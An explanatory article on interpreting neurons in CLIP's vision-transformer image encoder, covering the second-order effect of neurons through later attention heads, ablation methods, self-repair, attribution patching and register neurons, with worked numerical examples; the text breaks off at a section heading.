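# Second-Order Effects of CLIP Neurons: How Neurons Shape the Image Embedding Through Later Attention Heads

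## CLIP's image encoder and the neurons inside it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI introduced in 2021. A CLIP model turns images and text into vectors, or lists of numbers, in one shared space, so the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for the sentence "a photo of a dog". Other systems use these vectors to classify images, separate objects from their backgrounds and generate new images from text.

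Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computation inside neural networks, want to know what the individual parts of CLIP do. The smallest parts they usually study are neurons, and the image encoder of even a small CLIP model has tens of thousands of them. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) proposed characterising a neuron by its second-order effect, which is its contribution to the final image vector through attention heads in later layers. Their proposal depends on how OpenAI trained CLIP and how its image encoder is built.

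### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into CLIP's joint embedding space, a vector space where images and texts can be compared. The resulting vectors are called image embeddings and text embeddings.

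Radford and colleagues first tried to make the network predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. Predicting only which caption belongs to which image was much more efficient, so they trained CLIP to do that instead. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, CLIP has to pick out the N true pairs among the N × N possible ones. They used batches of 32,768 images, so each batch has about 1.07 billion false pairs. The training is called "contrastive" because it pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart.

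"Together" and "apart" refer to cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

sim(image, text) = ⟨image embedding, text embedding⟩ / (‖image embedding‖ · ‖text embedding‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

### Classifying images without further training

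A trained CLIP model can classify images for a task it never trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog." and passes the sentences through the text encoder. CLIP then assigns the image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. The template helps because CLIP's training captions are seldom single words, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

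Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "A photo of a dog." and 0.24 with "A photo of a cat." The model multiplies both by 100 and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. The dog caption's probability is e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁴), or about 95%, and the cat caption's is about 5%, even though their cosine similarities differ by only 0.03.

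Real gaps are of a similar size. In an example on the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model compares a picture of a diagram with three texts and assigns probabilities of 0.993 to "a diagram", 0.004 to "a dog" and 0.003 to "a cat". Those probabilities imply that the cosine similarity for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog".

A class score is the dot product of the image embedding with a fixed text vector, so if the embedding is a sum of parts, each part adds its own amount to the score. This matters for interpretability because it shows how much each part contributes to each class. (Dividing by the length of the image embedding rescales all class scores equally, so it never changes which class scores highest.) In the example above, if one part of the image embedding supplies 0.05 of the dog's 0.27 and 0.01 of the cat's 0.24, then removing it leaves scores of 0.22 and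 0.23 before rescaling, and the label changes to cat.

### The vision transformer

Radford and colleagues trained five image encoders of an older convolutional design and three vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the transformer, which was designed for text, and gave it pieces of an image, called patches, in place of words. The work on second-order effects mainly tests ViT-B/32, the smallest of CLIP's three vision transformers. The "B" stands for "base", a size class, and 32 is the side of a patch in pixels.

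ViT-B/32 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. Each patch has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and a learned linear map turns those values into a vector of 768 numbers. This gives 49 patch tokens, and the model includes one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. It also adds a learned position embedding to each of the 50 tokens, because the network would otherwise have no information about where each patch was in the image.

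The tokens then pass through 12 layers. Every layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network). Neither block replaces the tokens. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

tokens ← tokens + attention(tokens)
tokens ← tokens + MLP(tokens)

Each token's running sum is called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers exchange information. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

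After the last layer, the model multiplies the class token's state, a vector of 768 numbers, by a projection matrix P to get the image embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. It discards the final states of the 49 patch tokens.

Because the class token's final state is a sum, the image embedding is too. In their earlier paper, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2024), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt write this sum as the projected starting value of the class token plus one projected term for each attention block and each MLP block. ViT-B/32 has 25 terms in total. Each is a vector in the joint embedding space, so one can compare it with text embeddings just as one compares a whole image.

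Both papers leave layer normalisation out of their main formulas. Before every block and again before the final projection, it subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Once the mean and standard deviation are known for a given image, this only rescales the vector and adds a constant, so the result can still be written as a sum. Gandelsman and colleagues use the formulas that include layer normalisation in the neuron paper's experiments.

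The dimensions below come from the tables in the papers by Radford and colleagues and by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with the totals calculated by multiplication. The neuron experiments were partly repeated on ViT-L/14, a larger model.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (patches + class token) | 49 + 1 = 50 | 256 + 1 = 257 |
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 1,024 |
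| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| Attention heads in total | 144 | 384 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Neurons in total | 36,864 | 98,304 |
| Size of the image embedding | 512 | 768 |

Layer numbers start at zero in this literature, so the layers of ViT-B/32 run from 0 to 11. The earlier paper labels a head in the last of ViT-L's 24 layers "L23.H12".

### What a neuron is

The MLP block applies the same computation to each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector of 768 numbers by an input matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function called GELU to each, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get back to 768. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero.

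A neuron is one of those 3,072 channels, taken after the GELU. For a given image it has one activation per token, so a single neuron in ViT-B/32 yields 50 numbers for each image. It also has an output vector w, the column of the output matrix that belongs to it. The activations change with the image, whereas w has been fixed since the end of training. What the neuron adds to the residual stream of token i is the product of the two:

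eᵢ = pᵢ · w

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, a single number, and w has 768 entries. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on the patch that shows a dog's ear and 0 everywhere else, it adds 2w to the residual stream of that patch and nothing to the other 49 tokens. A stronger activation would add a longer vector in the same direction. The neuron can't add a vector in any other direction, except the exact opposite when GELU outputs a slightly negative value.

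The MLP block's output for one token is the sum of these products over all 3,072 neurons, plus a constant. A layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues make the same observation about language models and expect it to make the stream unusually hard to interpret.

### What an attention head does

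Attention is the only operation in the transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention block consists of several heads (12 in ViT-B/32) that work in parallel and add their outputs together. Each head does two things, which Elhage and colleagues showed can be written as separate factors.

One factor is the attention weights. For each token that receives information, the head compares that token's "query" vector with every token's "key" vector, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. Only the class token's weights directly affect the image embedding, because the model computes the embedding from that token. Each head in ViT-B/32 therefore has 50 relevant weights per image, one for each patch and one for the class token itself.

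The OV matrix (for "output-value") is the other factor. It is a fixed linear map, 768 × 768 in ViT-B/32, which the head applies to whatever vector a token holds. With aᵢ for the class token's weight on token i, W for the head's OV matrix and zᵢ for the vector that token i holds when it enters the block, the head adds this to the class token:

Σᵢ aᵢ W zᵢ

If a head gives weight 0.6 to the patch with the dog's ear and 0.4 to the class token, it adds 0.6 times the transformed vector of the ear patch and 0.4 times that of the class token. The weights determine how much each token counts but don't affect how the head transforms it, because W is the same for all images and tokens. Each OV matrix in ViT-B/32 works through only 768 / 12 = 64 internal dimensions, so a head's output can vary along at most 64 directions of the 768 available.

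The formula is linear in the token vectors as long as the attention weights are fixed. But the weights depend on the tokens through the queries and keys, so a change in a patch token can also change where a later head attends. In their neuron paper, Gandelsman and colleagues follow only the effect through the OV matrix, and they list the effect on queries and keys among the things they did not analyse.

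### Measuring what a component contributes

Researchers test whether a component of the network matters by removing it and measuring how much the model's accuracy drops. They usually remove it by mean-ablation, which replaces the component's contribution on each test image with its average contribution over a set of images.

The average is a better replacement than zero because a component may add nearly the same vector for every image. This constant carries no information about the particular image, but deleting it could still distort the scores. Mean-ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation between images, which could help distinguish a dog from a cat.

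Accuracy nearly always means zero-shot classification accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing would get 0.1% right, and a drop of one percentage point means 500 more photographs are misclassified. The neuron paper computes its averages from about 5,000 ImageNet training images, so they are separate from the photographs used to measure accuracy. The earlier paper computed its averages on the validation set itself.

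ImageNet accuracy is convenient to measure but covers only some of CLIP's abilities. ImageNet's classes are common nouns, while CLIP also picked up some ability to read text in pictures, recognise actions and tell where a photograph was taken. Removing a component that serves only one of those abilities could leave the ImageNet score almost unchanged. The earlier paper found specialised heads in ViT-L, including one whose output mostly tracks geographical location and another that tracks the number of objects. A large drop in accuracy after mean-ablation is therefore good evidence that a component matters, but a small drop is much weaker evidence that it does not.

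### From patch tokens to the class token

A neuron in ViT-B/32 has 50 activations for an image, 49 of which belong to patch tokens. CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token alone, and MLP blocks can't move information between tokens. The neuron's contributions to the patch tokens, eᵢ = pᵢ · w, can therefore affect the embedding only if a later attention head moves them to the class token, transforming them with its OV matrix. In the last layer, these contributions have no effect on the embedding because no attention block follows.

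## Why direct and indirect effects both miss what a neuron does

Interpretability researchers already had two ways of measuring a neuron's contribution. The direct effect is only what the neuron adds directly to the class token. The indirect effect is the total change in the image embedding when researchers replace the neuron's activations. Gandelsman and colleagues argue that neither measure is very useful for CLIP's neurons, because the direct effects are nearly constant and later layers obscure the indirect ones.

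### The direct effect

To get a neuron's direct effect, one takes its contribution to the class token (token 0) and multiplies it by the projection matrix P:

direct effect = P e₀ = p₀ · P w

This is a version of the "logit lens", which the blogger nostalgebraist described for language models in 2020. The logit lens applies a network's final output step directly to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the layers in between.

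The direct effect formula uses only the neuron's activation on the class token, so a neuron that is active only on patches has a direct effect of zero, even if a later head copies its contributions to the class token.

The direct effects are also small when they aren't zero. In their earlier paper, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effects of all MLP blocks at once in three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP.

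| Model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, MLP direct effects averaged | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

The MLP blocks in ViT-B/16 add nearly the same vector to the embedding for every image, so averaging out the direct effects of all 36,864 neurons lowers accuracy by only about three points. When the researchers averaged out the last four attention layers as well as the earlier ones, accuracy fell drastically.

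The MLP blocks may still do a lot despite these numbers. The experiment changes the final sum after the network has finished running, so the embedding still includes their effects on later attention heads. The last attention layers, which matter so much, read tokens that the MLP blocks had already modified.

### The indirect effect

Measuring the indirect effect requires an intervention while the network runs. Gandelsman and colleagues replace a neuron's activation on each token with its average for that token over a dataset. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered tokens, and the researchers compare the new embedding with the original. The difference includes every route from the neuron to the output, including later heads, later MLP blocks and changes in where the heads attend. (Some papers call this quantity the "total effect" and use "indirect effect" for the part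 that excludes the direct route.)

One problem with this measurement is redundancy. Gandelsman and colleagues write that many CLIP neurons encode the same concept. If twenty neurons all push the embedding towards "dog", replacing one leaves nineteen, so the embedding hardly changes even though the replaced neuron was also pushing it towards "dog".

Other evidence on redundancy in CLIP is mixed and concerns larger components than neurons. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) looked for attention heads to switch off to improve CLIP's image representation. It switched off 31% of the heads in the base-size model, 34% in the large one and 40% in the huge one. The paper calls these heads redundant, but a head whose removal helps may be harmful without being duplicated by any other head.

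Whole layers of CLIP seem less replaceable. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), researchers progressively replaced layers' contributions with their averages in six vision models. Once the last few layers had been replaced, accuracy quickly fell to zero in CLIP and in DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Models trained on ImageNet itself kept much more of their accuracy.

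### Self-repair

The other problem is self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. This differs from redundancy, in which the other components' output does not change.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and measured each later layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred next word before and after the ablation.

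The researchers expected that ablating a layer would do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect alone, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own direct effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if an attention layer adds 1.0 to a word's score, ablating it lowers the score by only about 0.3.

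Later work disputes whether the network "repairs" anything. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of a signal inside four language models, instead of deleting it, while the models judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded nearly linearly to its strength, and 52 of those opposed it. They conclude that these 52 "counterweights" were already opposing the signal in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. They chose the 81 components because the components' weights pointed to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

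Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, also found opposition without ablation. In five of seven language model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. They cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found positive similarities between layers in vision transformers, so this pattern may not carry over to CLIP.

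### Self-repair in vision models

There is much less evidence for vision transformers. In *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025), researchers ablated attention heads whose visualisations resembled the input image, expecting the output to change a lot. For some heads it didn't, and the researchers wrote that this "likely reflects the Hydra effect", but they didn't check whether later heads had responded.

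Kousar and Zia (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which also mix information between tokens. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately. When only one block is removed, the remaining blocks evidently limit the damage. The result doesn't show whether they do so by changing what they do (self-repair) or because they already held the same information (redundancy).

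Kousar and Zia also tested whether ablation damage reflects the information that a block supplied. For each ablation, they made a control disturbance of the same size by shuffling its channels. In MambaVision, the control did almost as much damage as the real ablation of a single block. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation did up to 4.2 percentage points more damage than the control. An ablation can therefore lower accuracy partly because the network is sensitive to any disturbance there.

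None of these studies tracked individual neurons in CLIP and measured how later components responded. The main evidence for self-repair in CLIP is a comparison in the neuron paper.

### Comparing the two ablations on layer 9

Gandelsman and colleagues ablated all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 at once. CLIP still classified 52.3% of the ImageNet validation images correctly when they ablated the indirect effects, but only 29.6% when they ablated the second-order effects.

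Gandelsman and colleagues don't include the intact model's accuracy in their table, but Radford and colleagues reported about 63% for ViT-B/32 in the original CLIP paper. The exact baseline depends on the text templates, so the drops are only roughly 11 points for the indirect effects and 34 points for the second-order effects. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to self-repair. They also found that a neuron's indirect effects vary in many more directions than its second-order effects, which makes them harder to describe in words.

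However, part of the gap could come from the difference between the two ablation methods. Ablating the indirect effects changes the activations in layer 9, and layers 10 and 11 then run on the altered tokens. For the second-order ablation, the researchers run the network normally, work out what the heads in layers 10 and 11 copied from the layer-9 neurons to the class token, and replace that part of the final sum with its average, so no later layer processes the change.

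Suppose the layer-9 neurons raise an image's similarity to "dog" by 0.05 through later heads, and a later component always responds by lowering it by 0.02. If the researchers intervene in layer 9, both changes disappear and the similarity falls by the net 0.03. If they edit the final sum, they subtract the 0.05 but leave the −0.02 in place, so the similarity falls by 0.05, to 0.02 below what it would have been if the neurons had contributed nothing. The later component partly cancels the neurons' effect, as Ahmad and colleagues found in language models. No component replaces the neurons' contribution in this example.

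The result suggests that later layers offset some of the damage. The intervention in layer 9 cuts off every route to the output, including routes through later MLP blocks that the second-order ablation leaves intact. If the later layers only passed on what they received, we would normally expect the intervention to do at least as much damage as the second-order ablation. Redundancy is a poor explanation for the gap because both ablations remove all the neurons in layer 9, so duplicates within the layer can't help in either case, and duplicates in earlier layers are available in both.

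But the offset could take several forms. Later heads might supply the missing information, components that counteracted the removed part might weaken, or layer normalisation might scale up what remains of each token, because removing one part can lower the standard deviation it divides by. Ahmad and colleagues credit *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, with tracing part of self-repair to this rescaling, but in their own models they found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

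Researchers could tell these explanations apart in CLIP by using McGrath and colleagues' procedure to measure the direct effect of each later head and MLP block before and after ablating layer 9. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report this test. They also did not run a shuffled control like Kousar and Zia's, so some of the 11-point drop may come from the disturbance rather than from lost information.

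The intervention is the right test of how much CLIP's accuracy depends on layer 9. The second-order effect is more useful for finding out what a particular neuron writes into the embedding, though other components may partly cancel that contribution. The comparison ablated a whole layer, so the 29.6% doesn't show how much any single neuron matters.

### Attribution patching

The indirect effect is also expensive to measure. An exact measurement needs a separate run of the network for each neuron and each image, which means 36,864 runs per image for ViT-B/32. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described for language models in 2023, estimates all of these effects from one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, or how fast the output y changes as each activation a changes. The estimated effect of setting an activation to zero is then:

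effect ≈ a · ∂y/∂a

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the similarity to "dog" rises by 0.01 for each unit of activation, the estimate is 0.02. The estimate is exact if the similarity changes at that same rate as the activation falls to zero, but it can be badly wrong if the similarity levels off.

The gradient passes through all the later layers, so it includes their responses. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation in their language model was approximately linear, and the gradient captures linear responses. Attribution patching therefore reduces the compute needed to estimate the indirect effect but doesn't remove the influence of self-repair.

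In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) adapted attribution patching to CLIP, mainly to find features that the model relies on unexpectedly, for instance when a class name is ambiguous. They applied it to features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few feature vectors. Their autoencoder had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active per image, and worked on the class token after CLIP's last transformer block.

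No attention heads or MLP blocks come after that point. Attribution patching can differ from the logit lens here only because it accounts for how active a feature is and for the final normalisation and cosine similarity. Dreyer and colleagues showed that, if one ignores a small constant in the layer normalisation, the estimate is proportional to:

logit lens score − y · cos(feature, image embedding)

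The logit lens score is the cosine similarity between the feature's projected vector and the text embedding. The second term corrects for length, because a feature that points in nearly the same direction as the image embedding mostly makes the embedding longer, and cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose two features both have a logit lens score of 0.30, and the image's similarity to the text is 0.25. The expression gives 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10 for a feature whose cosine similarity with the image embedding is 0.8, and 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25 for one whose cosine similarity is 0.2.

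Dreyer and colleagues tested which scores best predict a feature's real influence, using 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. In the deletion test, they ranked an image's features by score and set the top ten to zero one after another. A good ranking makes the similarity between the image and its class name fall quickly. In the insertion test, they started with all features at zero and restored them in ranked order, so a good ranking makes the similarity recover quickly.

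On ViT-L/14, attribution patching gave the fastest recovery and did better than the logit lens alone in both tests. Multiplying the logit lens score by the feature's activation closed most of the gap in the deletion test, but not in the insertion test. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the correction term matters more when only a few features are present. Ranking features by activation alone did poorly, and in the two largest models some highly active features contributed nothing to the class score or lowered it.

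The advantage of attribution patching also depended on the images used to compute the scores. In another version of the deletion test, Dreyer and colleagues averaged each feature's scores over 500 random images instead of images of the target class. Every method that uses reference images then did much worse, and the plain logit lens, which needs no images, performed best.

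## Computing a neuron's effect through later attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues calculate the second-order effect from the network's fixed weights and the values CLIP already computes when it processes an image, without ablation or a backward pass. They trace a neuron's contribution through each later attention head to the class token and into the embedding, then sum the results.

### From one neuron through one head

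A neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 adds pᵢ · w (its activation times its output vector) to each token i. This contribution is one of the terms in the token's vector zᵢ when the token reaches an attention head in layer 10.

The head adds Σᵢ aᵢ W zᵢ to the class token. Its OV matrix W acts on each term of zᵢ separately, so the neuron's term becomes aᵢ W (pᵢ w). The attention weight aᵢ and the activation pᵢ are single numbers, while W and w are the same for every token, so the sum over tokens simplifies:

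Σᵢ aᵢ W (pᵢ w) = (Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ) · W w

Multiplying this vector by the projection matrix P gives the neuron's contribution to the image embedding through this head:

s · v, where s = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ and v = P W w

The number s changes from image to image. The vector v has 512 entries and depends only on the network's weights, so one can compute it without any images.

Because the attention weights sum to 1, s is an average of the neuron's activations over the 50 tokens, weighted by the attention each token receives from this head. If a neuron is active only on the patch with a dog's ear, s is large for a head that attends to the ear and close to zero for a head that attends to the sky.

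### Adding up the heads

The neuron's second-order effect on an image is the sum of these contributions over every head in every later layer:

second-order effect = Σₕ sₕ vₕ = Σₕ Σᵢ (pᵢ aₕᵢ) · (P Wₕ w)

Here h runs over the later heads and i over the tokens. The sum starts with the layer after the neuron's own because each layer's attention block comes before its MLP block.

The sum over tokens includes the class token because a later head may transform the neuron's contribution there and add the result back to the class token. This contribution is part of the second-order effect and is separate from the neuron's direct effect.

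A head's contribution to the embedding splits without approximation into one share for each term in the token vectors. A neuron's second-order effect is the sum of its shares over the later heads.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has only three tokens, the class token and two patches, and there are two later heads, A and B. The embedding has two dimensions instead of 512. The neuron's activations and the heads' attention weights are:

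| | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Weighted average s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Attention weight, head A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Attention weight, head B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For head A, the weighted average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.5. For head B, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. If the neuron's fixed vector is (1, 0) through head A and (0.2, 0.4) through head B, its second-order effect is:

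1.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0.2, 0.4) = (1.6, 0.2)

The neuron's direct effect on this image is zero.

Now suppose that the neuron is active only on patch 2, so its activations are (0, 0, 1), and the attention weights stay the same. The weighted averages fall to 0.1 for head A and 0.3 for head B, and the effect becomes:

0.1 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (0.2, 0.4) = (0.16, 0.12)

The new effect is smaller and points about 30 degrees away from the original, which can change the text it matches best. If the text embedding of "dog" is (1, 0) and that of "grass" is (0.6, 0.8), the original effect has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "dog" and 0.69 with "grass", while the new effect has similarities of 0.80 and 0.96. The neuron's output vector w is the same in both cases, but head A dominates the sum in one and head B has more influence in the other.

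Doubling all the activations would double the length of the effect without changing its direction. The direction depends on the ratio between the heads' weighted averages, so it changes when the neuron is active on different patches or the heads attend to different places.

### How many directions a neuron can use

Through each later head, a neuron moves the image embedding along one fixed direction, and the image determines only how far. The neuron's total second-order effect is a weighted sum of these directions, so for every image it lies in their span, which has at most as many dimensions as there are later heads.

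For a neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32, the later heads are those in layers 10 and 11. Each layer has 12 heads, so there are 24 directions, one per head, in the 512-dimensional embedding space. A neuron in layer 8 has 36 later heads, and a neuron in layer 10 has 12.

GELU never outputs less than about −0.17, so a weighted average of a neuron's activations can't fall below that. A neuron can therefore push the embedding far along vₕ but only slightly in the opposite direction. Relative to the neuron's average effect, however, an image can shift the embedding in either direction.

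Twenty-four is an upper limit, because the fixed vectors of different heads may point in similar directions or some weighted averages may always be small. Gandelsman and colleagues found that a single direction approximates a neuron's second-order effect well enough to preserve accuracy. Researchers studying CLIP's ResNet models have also analysed individual neuron-head pairs, for which the formula itself gives the fixed direction.

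### Layer normalisation

The formulas above leave out layer normalisation. Gandelsman and colleagues put it back by writing it as a scale and a shift:

LN(x) = A ∗ x + B, where A = γ / √(σ² + ε) and B = β − μA

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's vector x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The symbol ∗ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

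A neuron's contribution passes through two of these steps on its way to the embedding: the one before the later head's attention block, with scale A′ and shift B′, and the one before the projection, with scale A and shift B. The vector P W w then becomes:

P (A ∗ W (A′ ∗ w + B′/c′) + B/c)

The shifts don't belong to any particular neuron, so Gandelsman and colleagues divide them equally among all the neurons that could contribute, using the constants c and c′. This is a bookkeeping choice. It makes little difference to their experiments, because most of what the shifts add is constant and mean-ablation leaves constants in place. (The printed formula gives A′ the number of the neuron's own layer. This looks like a misprint, since the head works on tokens that its own layer has normalised.)

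Gandelsman and colleagues call the vector part of their main formula "input-independent". With layer normalisation this is no longer strictly true, because A and A′ contain the standard deviations, which differ between images and, in the case of A′, between tokens. But a standard deviation is a single number, so one can move it out of the vector and into the weighted average. Leaving out ε and the shifts, the contribution through one head is still s · v, with:

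s = (1/σ) Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ / σᵢ and v = P (γ ∗ W (γ′ ∗ w))

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of token i when it enters the head's attention block, σ is the standard deviation of the class token before the projection, and γ′ is the learned scale before the attention block. The direction is fixed, as before, but the token's standard deviation now affects how much its activation contributes.

In the example, suppose patch 1 has a standard deviation of 2 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Patch 1's activation then counts only half as much, the weighted averages become 0.8 and 0.4, and the effect changes from (1.6, 0.2) to (0.88, 0.16). A neuron therefore contributes little through a token whose vector is very long, unless its activation there is also very high.

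The standard deviations come from the normal run of the network. A neuron's contribution is part of each token's vector and so affects the vector's standard deviation, but the formula holds that standard deviation fixed. It therefore misses any rescaling that switching the neuron off would cause.

### The cost of the calculation

One forward pass gives all the activations, attention weights and standard deviations needed for an image, so computing the second-order effects of the 3,072 neurons in layer 9 on 5,000 images takes 5,000 passes. Measuring the neurons' indirect effects exactly would take more than 15 million.

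Separating the image-dependent number from the fixed vector also reduces storage. Layer 9 has 3,072 × 24 = 73,728 neuron-head pairs. Their vectors can be computed once, leaving only 73,728 weighted averages to store per image. Storing each neuron's effect as a 512-number vector would take about 1.6 million numbers per image, or 21 times as many.

Gandelsman and colleagues ran all their experiments on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The method involves no training, and its running time is proportional to the number of images and the time the model takes to run. Their slowest experiment, mean-ablating the second-order effects of ViT-L/14 layer by layer, took five days. The instructions for their code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome* (2024) reproduces, show how to process one MLP layer at a time, with layer 9 as the example.

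### Routes through several heads

The second-order effect covers only routes that pass through a single head, so it leaves out routes through several heads. For example, a head in layer 10 can copy part of a layer-9 neuron's contribution from patch 1 to patch 2, and a head in layer 11 can then copy it from patch 2 to the class token. Elhage and colleagues described such chains in language models and call them "virtual attention heads".

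If the attention weights are fixed, a chain of two heads works much like a single head: its contribution is a fixed vector, P W₂ W₁ w, multiplied by a number that depends on the image. Suppose that in the worked example head A is in layer 10 and head B is in layer 11, and that through head A, patch 2 attends to patch 1 and to itself with weight 0.5 each. Patch 2 then receives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 times the transformed output vector. Head B attends to patch 2 with weight 0.3, so this route contributes 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 times the chain's fixed vector.

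A layer-9 neuron has 24 routes through one head and 12 × 12 = 144 through two. A layer-8 neuron has 36 routes through one head, 432 through two and 1,728 through three. A layer-10 neuron has only 12 routes, each through one head, so omitting the longer routes doesn't affect it. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report how much the longer routes contribute. Many may contribute very little, since each additional attention step averages over tokens again, but the formula doesn't show whether they do.

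### Routes through other neurons

A neuron can also change the activations of neurons in later layers. Because GELU isn't linear, there is no unique way to divide a later neuron's output among the neurons that influenced it. Suppose a layer-10 neuron receives −3 from constant terms and +2 from each of two layer-9 neurons. Its total input is 1, and its output after GELU is about 0.84. If one of the layer-9 neurons were inactive, the input would be −1 and the output about −0.16. Removing either neuron therefore eliminates the entire positive activation, so they can't both get full credit for it.

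The second-order formula avoids the problem by counting only a neuron's own output vector towards its effect. Whatever the layer-10 neuron adds to the tokens counts as its own effect, even if it was active only because of the layer-9 neurons. An early-layer neuron that later neurons depend on may therefore be essential and still have a tiny second-order effect. Gandelsman and colleagues list interactions between neurons among the mechanisms they did not analyse.

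### Effects on where heads attend

The formula also keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the normal run, although a neuron can change them through the tokens' queries and keys. A neuron could strongly affect the embedding this way without adding any information about the image to it.

The clearest known case involves a few patch tokens whose vectors become much longer than those of other patches. These tokens mostly appear in uninformative areas such as plain backgrounds, and the class token attends to them heavily. Darcet and colleagues described these outliers and eliminated them by training models with extra empty tokens, called registers, where the long vectors could form instead.

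Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, including Gandelsman and Efros, traced the outliers to individual neurons in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and recorded the length of the longest patch vector after every attention and MLP block. This length jumped after the MLP block in layer 6, and the class token's strongest attention to any single patch rose soon afterwards. They compared the activations of all layer 6 neurons on the top outlier patch with those on a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations on the outlier.

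To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the outlier positions and kept the ten neurons in layers 0 to 5 with the highest averages. They call these register neurons. They are in earlier layers than the handful in layer 6, but changing them also changes the activations there.

Next, they tested whether these neurons control where the outliers appear. For each of the ten, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation on all other tokens to zero. The long vector appeared on the chosen patch, and the class token attended to that patch. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. So the effect depends on the register neurons' output vectors, which have unusually large entries in the same few dimensions.

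### How much accuracy depends on register neurons

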